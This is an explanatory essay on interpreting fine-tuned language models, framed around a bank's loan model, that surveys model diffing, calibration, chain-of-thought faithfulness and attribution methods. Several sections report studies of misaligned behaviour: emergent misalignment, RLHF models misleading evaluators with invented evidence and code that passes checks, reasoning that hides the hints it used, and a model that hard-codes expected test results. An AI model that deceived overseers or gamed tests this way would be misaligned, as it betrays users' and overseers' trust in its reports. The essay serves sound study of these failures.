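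To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour these features explain, the researchers added the crosscoder's features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding all the features moved the output 59% of the way to the real chat model's over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens, so the features explain the start of an answer better than the rest. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct did slightly better than the features. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that training created from one that already existed and now responds to different texts.

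In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare two kinds of post-training. They trained copies of the same model on the same maths problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on complete worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Fine-tuning added many features that were almost entirely specific to the new model and removed a good number of old ones, while reinforcement learning added and removed few. Their crosscoder used the same kind of length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the features that appeared new were probably already in the original model. The difference between the two methods may well hold, since the flaw affected both comparisons.

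They also picked out 50 features in one model and 16 in another that seemed to help the maths-trained version with other subjects, and increased them in the base model. It then correctly answered between 12.5% and 55.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong, depending on the subject. The larger gains are striking, but the smaller ones may mean very little, because many of the questions were multiple-choice with four or five options, and random guessing would get 20–25% of those right.

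A bank might also want to compare its model with a rival vendor's. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the crosscoder for models with different designs by reserving some features for each model in advance. Comparing the American model Llama 3.1 with the Chinese model Qwen3, they found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. In a simulation where they knew the real differences, their version found more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

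### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

If fine-tuning covers a single subject, a much cruder comparison can reveal the subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given an odd trait so that others can study it. They came from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts about baking or an abortion vote in Kansas, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences.

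The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words, which included "stocks" and "investments" for the model trained on risky advice. They also added a multiple of the difference to each model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When they did this to the cat model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer was about cats.

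A second language model, GPT-5, then tried to identify what each organism had been trained for. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. It identified more specific details in 30% of cases with the differences and 1% without them. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some noise, but too little to explain the gap.

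The differences seem to come from overfitting. Every training text concerned the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by favoring that subject whatever the input. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed in ordinary web text, even at one part web text to ten parts training text. At equal parts, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified the purpose of the training.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to find individual features behind such traits. Ordinary crosscoders do badly at this because they use their limited number of active features to represent what the two models share, which is nearly everything. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds a second training target, which is to predict x′ − x, the change in activations between the models, from those features alone. The researchers also fed both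 models some answers that each had written, since the effects of fine-tuning show up there.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested ten model organisms. For each, it took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and checked whether adding or subtracting each feature's direction changed the model's behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that passed this test in all ten cases, while the best of the other crosscoders did so in six. When the method was run on two identical copies of a model, every feature's ratio stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so it produced no false difference. The paper calls the other crosscoders' failures "false positives", but they are misses, because those crosscoders failed to find a change that was there.

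These results may not carry over to the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Narrow Finetuning* used its method on ordinary chat training and found minimal or no traces, and it warns that deliberately altered models may be poor stand-ins for models with broad post-training. Chat training covers thousands of subjects and has several aims, so no single subject affects how the model processes everything. The crosscoder results on Gemma show that some effects of chat training can still be interpreted, but those results come from the middle layer of a small model.

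The bank's own fine-tuning lies somewhere in between. It covers one subject, as the organisms' training did, and the study found weaker but partly detectable traces in models that developers had adapted to a professional field. So an auditor might well discover from the activations that the bank's model was trained on loan files. But the bank already knows that, and wants to know what the model learned from them. A trace that only shows the subject was loans doesn't reveal whether postcodes affect the model's output.

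### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The models then gave malicious advice on topics unrelated to code and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure, so the effect depended on the request as well as the code.

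Kassem and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or recklessness about extreme sports. In each they found one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Adding the first feature's direction produced more harmful answers in all three kinds of model. In the model trained on bad medical advice, it often produced risky financial advice, which suggests the feature tracks something broader than medicine. The texts that activate it most strongly include cryptocurrency speculation and manipulative role-play.

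Adding the same direction to the original model, before any bad training, also produced harmful answers, so fine-tuning seems to have activated an existing tendency. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers, but less reliably than adding it had caused them. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about what they called persona features, after searching through about a thousand candidates.

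These experiments show that a bank can't judge what fine-tuning did to its model by testing it on loans alone. If the officer also uses the model to draft letters or explain a regulation, those answers come from the same altered weights. But the experiments used bad advice written on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary business records, such as the bank's loan files, have such effects.

### Is the model as sure as it should be?

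The officer can't see features, but she can see how confident an answer looks. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

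where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the bank asks its model 100 questions about lending rules. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. As Xiao and colleagues note, a model that gave 25% to every option of every four-option question would have an ECE of zero, but it would do no better than guessing. The officer needs high confidence to go with right answers, so that she can check the low-confidence answers more carefully.

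OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on exam questions and the post-trained one was not. More recent models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training, together with the chat format that people normally use, raised average accuracy by nearly five percentage points, but it also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.06 to 0.22. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

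The chat format caused only a small part of the increase. Asking the models to state their confidence, either as a percentage or by choosing a phrase such as "somewhat high", didn't remove the problem.

One likely cause of this overconfidence is preference collapse, in which a model puts nearly all the probability on one of two answers. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all the probability on one option whether or not it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the overconfidence to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

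Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix overconfidence, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the model Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning on maths problems and found that its confidence rose during training. The paper's measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

One of several proposed remedies is to include the model's confidence in the reward. The model must state a probability q that its answer is right. A simple version of the reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts (q − 1)² if the answer is right or q² if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question then scores best by stating 60%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of this general kind improved calibration but reduced accuracy. *Beyond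 Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a newer method that improved both calibration and accuracy on maths and code.

Xiao and colleagues instead repaired models after preference training by fine-tuning them further on questions from a particular field. This cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. Their theory predicts that a model can be perfectly calibrated up to some level of accuracy, but that fine-tuning it for accuracy beyond that level worsens its calibration.

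Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a remedy that needs no training. The models they tested were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how they asked. If the officer wants to know how sure the model is about "decline", she might do better to open a new conversation, present "decline" as her own view and ask how likely it is to be right. The finding is a little surprising, because preference training also tends to make models agree with users, which should raise their confidence in users' answers.

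All these experiments used questions with known answers. A developer can reward a model for saying 60% when it is right 60% of the time only if someone can check the answers. Nobody can check predictions about the applicants the bank turned away, so the bank would have to hope that a model that is well calibrated on exam questions is also well calibrated in its predictions about cafés.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

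Training on human approval can also affect the officer's ability to spot mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was right. Some answers responded to questions about a long text, and others were computer programs. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could compare how accurately people judged the model's answers before and after RLHF.

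After RLHF, people accepted the models' answers more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the question task and 18 on the programming task. On the question task, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it produced faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the checks people wrote for them.

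Nobody had asked for this result, but the reward depended on whether an answer looked right, and a wrong answer can look right to a person with only a few minutes to check it. The models are now old, and the researchers set the evaluators' time limits. Someone with all afternoon and the full text might have caught more errors. But a loan officer with twenty minutes for an application is in a position closer to that of the evaluators.

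Retraining can seriously harm an officer's decisions even if neither the model's accuracy nor her habits change. In the earlier example, the officer accepted half the wrong recommendations of a model with 90% accuracy and was right in 90.5% of cases. If retraining made the wrong recommendations more convincing, so that she accepted 74% of them, she would be right in 88.1% of cases. She would then do better to accept every recommendation, which would make her right in 90% of cases.

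### The next version

People learn how to use an adviser partly by watching its mistakes. After six months, a loan officer may know that the model underrates new businesses and often mishandles seasonal income. But her knowledge is about one set of weights, which the bank or its supplier can replace overnight.

The maths-trained models of Shi and colleagues show how outdated a measured error rate can become after post-training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions raised its score on a set of competition problems from 40% to 69%, but its score on a test of everyday common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1%. An error rate measured on the common-sense questions before fine-tuning would have been too low by a factor of about three. Some of the fall may come from answers in an unexpected form rather than lost knowledge, but the user gets a wrong answer either way. The copy trained by reinforcement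 learning improved as much at maths and still scored 76.1% on common sense, so a buyer could hardly have distinguished the two models by their maths scores alone.

Explanations can go out of date in the same way. The researchers saved copies of each model at intervals during training and listed the 50 features that most distinguished each copy from the original. During reinforcement learning, consecutive lists had almost nothing in common. This may exaggerate the change, because they trained a separate crosscoder for each copy, and features from separate crosscoders are hard to match. But the same method found a good deal of overlap between the fine-tuned copies, so it could detect stability.

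Users may get little warning when an update changes a model's behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering before it was released. That claim is hypothetical and concerns a single case. Model diffing would also require access to both versions' internals, which the bank doesn't have for a model it rents. After an update, the officer would see the same screen as the day before. If she had worked out that a different postcode turned "decline" into "approve", she would have to run the applications again to find out whether it still did.

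## Can a model explain its own answers?

The easiest way for the loan officer to get an explanation is to ask the model. It will write a fluent one within seconds, whatever it recommended. She may get a chain of thought, a summary of one, or an explanation the model writes after answering. Each relates differently to the model's recommendation to decline.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so a sentence such as "the café's debts are high relative to its income" becomes input for everything after it, including the answer "decline". A chain of thought can therefore be part of how the model reaches its answer, just as written working is part of how most people do long division. But the application stays in the input too, so the postcode can affect the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning.

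Some developers keep the chain of thought private and show users a summary, which another model usually writes. The postcode might appear in the original but not in the summary, and nobody outside the company could compare the two.

If the officer asks "why did you decline this?" after the model has answered, its input already contains both the application and the word "decline". It can produce a likely explanation from these without drawing on the calculation behind the answer, just as it could explain a decision by one of her colleagues. Some much older programs could explain their own advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. MYCIN could list the rules it had applied because its developers had written them as rules, but a language model has no such list.

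### Planting a hint

Nobody can see directly what produced an answer, so researchers most often test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt and measuring its effect. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models several example questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

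The AI developer Anthropic repeated the test on newer models that write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The measure is

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers)

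When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Anthropic had reported. Young's suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge, another language model, accepted looser acknowledgments. The choice of judge greatly affects the score. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one judge and 98.9% with a combination of keyword matching and a panel of three others.

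How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When a hint changed their answer, models acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases if it was a leaked answer key, 53.9% if it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% if it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The hints in a bank's files probably resemble the last two. An application might contain a note that the branch manager has doubts, or that the model turned down the same café last year.

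A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared models' chains of thought with the answers users see in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 visible answers. Keyword matching is crude, since a model might mention the professor only to disagree with him, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A loan officer who reads only the final answer will miss many influences that she could have seen in the chain of thought.

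The test covers only influences that the researchers planted. A model could get a perfect score by mentioning every hint from a professor or an answer key, and still leave the postcode's influence out of the explanation it gives her.

Safety researchers often settle for a weaker standard, monitorability, which requires only that a reader can detect a certain kind of behaviour from the chain of thought. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's chain of thought had become less monitorable.

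### Answers that come before the reasoning

Sometimes a model's answer is settled before the model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for such cases in five small chat models, using yes-or-no questions. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction. The more closely the activations for a new question aligned with that direction, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes".

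To measure how well this worked, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For every model, it was at least 0.988 on two of the four tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles. Reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles, so the models seem to have worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

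Researchers may be able to predict an answer that the model hasn't yet fixed, so Cox and colleagues added multiples of the direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding an unrelated direction of the same size did. The model's reasoning also changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

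Similarly, if the café's postcode has already pushed a model towards "decline", the model may select or invent facts about debts to support that answer. The officer can at least check an invented fact. But the models in this study had at most 9 billion weights, and when the researchers tried the same thing on a model trained for reasoning, its answers rarely changed.

### Does reinforcement learning help or hurt?

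Two papers from 2026 changed the reasoning itself and reached apparently opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted bad arguments. For each of 7,186 problems, from maths and code to legal decisions, they had another model write a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed it at the start of the tested model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Suppose the bank's model would normally argue for "approve", and the inserted passage mistakes the café's monthly income for its annual income. If the model continues to "decline", it is wrong but faithful, because the answer follows from the text. If it seems to accept the passage and then outputs "approve", the officer can't tell from the text where "approve" came from. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction and count it as unfaithful.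 Their full definition is

RF = 1 if χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1, and otherwise 0

where o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the insertion. χ is 1 if the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion throughout, or if the model points out the flaw that made it change course. κ is 1 if the insertion changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases failed. The models did worst on code and maths, where on average 24% and 28% of cases were faithful, and best on legal decisions, at 70%. Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same base model at different stages of post-training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered MiMo-7B's score from 60.1% to 46.3% and Olmo-3-7B's from 61.4% to 50.9%. Applying it directly to the MiMo base model hardly changed the score (59.3% to 58.7%). Han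 and colleagues attribute the falls to rewards for a correct final answer and the right format, because neither requires the reasoning to lead to the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences instead. They gave a model its own reasoning back with one sentence missing and asked for the answer again. The necessity score is the share of deletions that change the answer:

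necessity = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[y₋ᵢ ≠ y]

Here n is the number of sentences, y is the original answer and y₋ᵢ is the answer without sentence i. GPT-5.4's necessity score was 0.1% when it judged whether film reviews were positive and 8.8% on school maths. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% on reviews and 4.8% on maths. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extensive reinforcement learning, scored about 88% on both. Two models labelled DeepSeek-R1 in the paper scored 36–40% on reviews and over 90% on maths. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use the steps they write, while most other models write steps that their answers don't depend on.

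The paper's evidence for the role of reinforcement learning is weak. The two "R1" models are smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so they learned from examples rather than through R1's reinforcement learning. The paper's classification of Grok-4's reasoning mode is circular, because it infers from the mode's behavior in the test that it was not trained by reinforcement learning. The paper also puts GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 among the general-purpose models, while Young lists both as trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.3% on reviews, so by Young's labels, models trained by reinforcement learning are at both ends of the scale.

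The results for o4-mini are also hard to believe. In another part of the test, the model saw the film review and one sentence of its own reasoning, and had to classify the review as positive or negative. It repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, although it had the whole review and random guessing would have matched that answer half the time. Shuffling the sentences of its reasoning changed its answer in 91% of cases. More likely, many of its replies were blank or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty caught a similar mistake themselves. A faulty program had given Claude Opus a necessity score of 73% on sorting news stories by topic, and the corrected program gave it 3.5%.

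Low scores are more believable, but they may not justify the word "decorative". After a sentence is deleted, the model gets the original question again with the remaining sentences, so it can work out what is missing. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with k independent routes to the answer should still have a necessity score of up to 1/k, so a score of 0.1% would imply an absurd thousand routes. But the film review is part of the question, so the model can still answer from it whichever sentence is deleted. The test shows that GPT-5.4 could do without any one sentence, but not whether it used the sentences when it first answered.

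The two papers also measure different things. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties of a chain of thought C that stands between a prompt P and an answer A:

sufficient: H(A | C) is low

complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

necessary: changing C changes A

H measures uncertainty, so reasoning is sufficient if a reader can tell from it what the answer will be. I measures information, so reasoning is complete if someone who has read it would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. If the postcode affects the answer "decline" and the reasoning never mentions the postcode, the reasoning is incomplete, even if the model depends on every sentence of it. Jia and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can have one of these properties without the others.

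This could explain why the two papers disagree about the same models. On maths, the distilled R1 models had necessity scores of 91–93%, but *RFEval* found only 31–33% of their cases faithful. A model may need its working to reach the right answer and still correct an inserted mistake without saying so. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time in Young's test, the second-highest rate, but *RFEval* found only 27.5% of its cases faithful, and Basu and Chakraborty found that it hardly depended on its steps. A bank that chose a model for its "faithfulness" would need to check which kind of faithfulness had been measured.

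Taken literally, *RFEval*'s definition fails a model that openly corrects the inserted mistake and returns to its first answer, because the insertion has changed nothing. Han and colleagues report that this failure was less common than inconsistency, but it could still count against models that are good at spotting errors.

Even so, their comparison of training stages deserves more weight than a comparison of different companies' products, and other controlled experiments point to the same conclusion. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and its reasoning seldom mentioned the guess. They also rewarded models for repairing programs to pass a set of visible tests. One model learned to write tables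 of the expected test results, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning almost never mentioned the tables.

The Anthropic study found a modest early benefit from reinforcement learning, which then levelled off, so the training doesn't always make reasoning less faithful.

### Bias that no single answer reveals

Another test compares the reasons a model gives with what it does when the input changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this test to hiring. They gave models a job description and a CV and asked whether the employer should interview the candidate. The model answered only yes or no in one version, and first wrote one or two sentences of reasoning in another. They varied details that signal race or sex, such as the candidate's name, and kept the qualifications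 the same, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from those details.

Earlier studies had suggested that instructing a model not to discriminate could remove racial and gender differences in its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that this instruction often failed once the prompt contained realistic material, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

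Suppose a model would interview 50 of 100 candidates under one set of names and 44 of the same 100 under another. The names then decide the outcome for at least six candidates. In each of these cases, the model can explain the rejection by citing a real weakness in the CV, such as little experience of managing people, as a human recruiter might well do. Nobody could find the bias by reading this explanation, even though the same weakness didn't prevent an interview when the name was different.

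Longer reasoning might have revealed more than one or two sentences could. The models also weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a name might slightly affect a model's answer without ever becoming a reason the model could write down. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias to below 2.5% in open models by finding the directions for race and sex in the models' activations and removing them. For the loan officer, the most useful part of the study is its method. Her bank could swap the postcodes in 500 old applications and count how many recommendations change, without asking the model for its reasons.

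### What self-explanations are good for

A reader can still learn a lot about what influenced a model's answer from an explanation that leaves out one influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations help predict its other answers. A second language model is given a question and the first model's answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a similar question, both with and without the first model's explanation. The increase in accuracy with the explanation is called the simulatability gain.

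The paper found that models' own explanations did help, and helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers. Any competent explanation might help by reminding a reader of considerations that usually matter, but a model's own explanation evidently also contained information specific to that model.

This result is consistent with the hint experiments. Those were designed to find cases where something improper changed the answer, while the predictions cover ordinary variations of ordinary questions. An explanation that mentions debts can correctly suggest that a café with lower debts would do better, yet leave out the postcode. The officer also can't tell from an average gain which explanations are misleading. The readers in this experiment were language models, which may get more information from an explanation than people do.

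### Training a model to report on itself

If post-training can make explanations less faithful, it might also make them more faithful. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, began by giving models preferences that the researchers knew exactly. A choice between two flats, for example, might depend on natural light, quiet and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight wₖ for each attribute and fine-tuned the models on example choices in which the better option was the one with the higher score

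Σₖ wₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the amount of attribute k. The examples never stated the weights. The researchers checked from new choices how far the models had adopted them, and then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could report this fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have got them from general knowledge of what people want in a flat.

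Further training on accurate reports made the models better at reporting their own preferences. The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, which is the result a bank would care about most. A loan officer would learn a good deal from an accurate report that the model gives debt twice the weight of trading history. But the researchers chose which attributes to ask about. If a bank asks only about debts, income and years in business, even an accurate report on all three won't reveal any influence from the postcode. A loan application also contains a covering letter and pages of accounts, and a few weights may not be enough to describe their influence.

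Other researchers have trained models to describe their internal calculations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used three tasks: describing what a feature responds to, predicting how the output would change if somebody replaced some of the activations, and predicting which parts of the input the answer depended on. On all three tasks, a model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, even when those models were more capable. This supports the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can use information about its own internals that an outsider couldn't reliably recover from its behaviour.

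The evidence that models can explain their own answers is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved substantially, including on new kinds of prompt. But when trained on the same data, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models were no better at estimating their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, than at estimating that of other models.

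The type of question may account for some of this disagreement. An outsider can learn from examples how a model behaves, but the examples don't show the model's individual features. In the paper that found privileged access, explainers did better on features the more closely they resembled the model they were explaining. If the officer only needs to predict behaviour, the lack of privileged access might even help her bank. It could train its own small model to predict what the rented one will do, instead of relying on the vendor's model to describe itself.

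A developer can also train the chain of thought directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to changed questions. The reward therefore depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a rater's opinion, as in ordinary preference training. They also instruct the model to include anything that could matter for highly similar questions. The method's success depends on which changes the developer includes. For example, if no training example changes the postcode, the model loses no reward by leaving the postcode out of its reasoning.

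Jia and colleagues kept the usual reward but changed how training adjusts the weights. In their most successful method, only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the adjustment. The program-repair model still cheated, but its reasoning now usually showed this. They also trained a model with 7 billion weights on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints after training. It followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of those cases. The ordinary model's reasoning did so less and less as training went on. This is encouraging because the training never involved hints, but results from one model of modest size can't show that the method would work on the largest ones.

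Asking a model for better explanations seems to achieve little. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote more steps, but its necessity score rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. They also propose rewarding a model when deleting a step changes its answer. However, they tried this only on a very small model with 200 problems, and did not measure whether the model's reasoning had become more faithful. A model could also earn this reward by becoming easily confused.

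*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to be consistent, and observes that a developer can make a model's description of its behaviour match that behaviour by changing either one. All the methods above try to make the description fit the behaviour, but the bank might prefer to change the behaviour. If the model states that it ignores postcodes, the bank can train it until swapping postcodes no longer changes its recommendations, then check the result on applications not used in the training.

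## Can an explanation be computed from outside the model?

The loan officer doesn't have to ask the model for its reasons. She learned something important by changing the café's postcode and running the application again. Software can make thousands of such changes and summarise the results. Many of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even if the bank can't see the model's weights.

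An attribution gives each part of the application a score for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, for example that the model would have recommended "approve" if the café's monthly income had been $2,000 higher. Many models also link their claims to sources, and people often treat these links as explanations too.

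### Scoring the parts of an application

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used attribution method called LIME. It deletes random words from a text, records the model's score for the damaged version, and repeats this thousands of times. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts these scores by adding a fixed amount wᵢ for each word that is still there. The amounts are the ones that minimise

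Σ π(z) · (f(z) − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²

where f(z) is the model's score for the damaged text z, and zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. LIME also limits how many words can have an amount other than zero, perhaps to ten. The result resembles an old-fashioned credit scorecard, but for a single application. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no such scorecard will be faithful if the model behaves too irregularly even for similar texts. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing this to the user.

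Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the facts in the application, and the payoff is the model's score. The share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

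where n is the number of facts, S runs through every set of facts that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the model's average score when it has only the facts in S. This is the same as revealing the facts one at a time, noting how much the score moves when fact i appears, and averaging over all possible orders. To hide a fact, the software usually replaces it with values from other applications, called the baseline, and averages the scores.

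Suppose the bank's model uses only two facts about the café and gives these approval scores:

| Facts the model has | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Payment history only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.20 |

With two facts there are two orders, so the shares are

income = ½(0.60 − 0.50) + ½(0.20 − 0.30) = 0

payment history = ½(0.30 − 0.50) + ½(0.20 − 0.60) = −0.30

The shares add up correctly, since 0.50 + 0 − 0.30 = 0.20. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the model's output, a missing fact must get a share of zero, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes more.

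Adding the café's income moves the score by 0.10 in each case, up when the payment history is hidden and down when it is known. Perhaps missed payments look worse when the owner could have afforded to pay. The two effects cancel out in the average, so an officer who sees these shares would probably conclude that the income didn't matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, Shapley values also give a share to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction.

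### What if the income were different?

The café owner might ask whether an extra $500 a month would help. An attribution of zero doesn't answer this, and no other number would, because the table has no score for this café with $500 more. Every score uses either the café's actual income or an average over other applicants' incomes. Two models could produce the same table, and therefore the same shares, even if the extra $500 would lead one to approve the café and the other to lower its score.

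Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the officer uses attributions to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a model's score. Let specificity be her chance of being right about a model whose score would rise, and sensitivity her chance of being right about one whose score would fall, each for the least favourable model of that kind. Then, whatever rule she uses,

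specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5.

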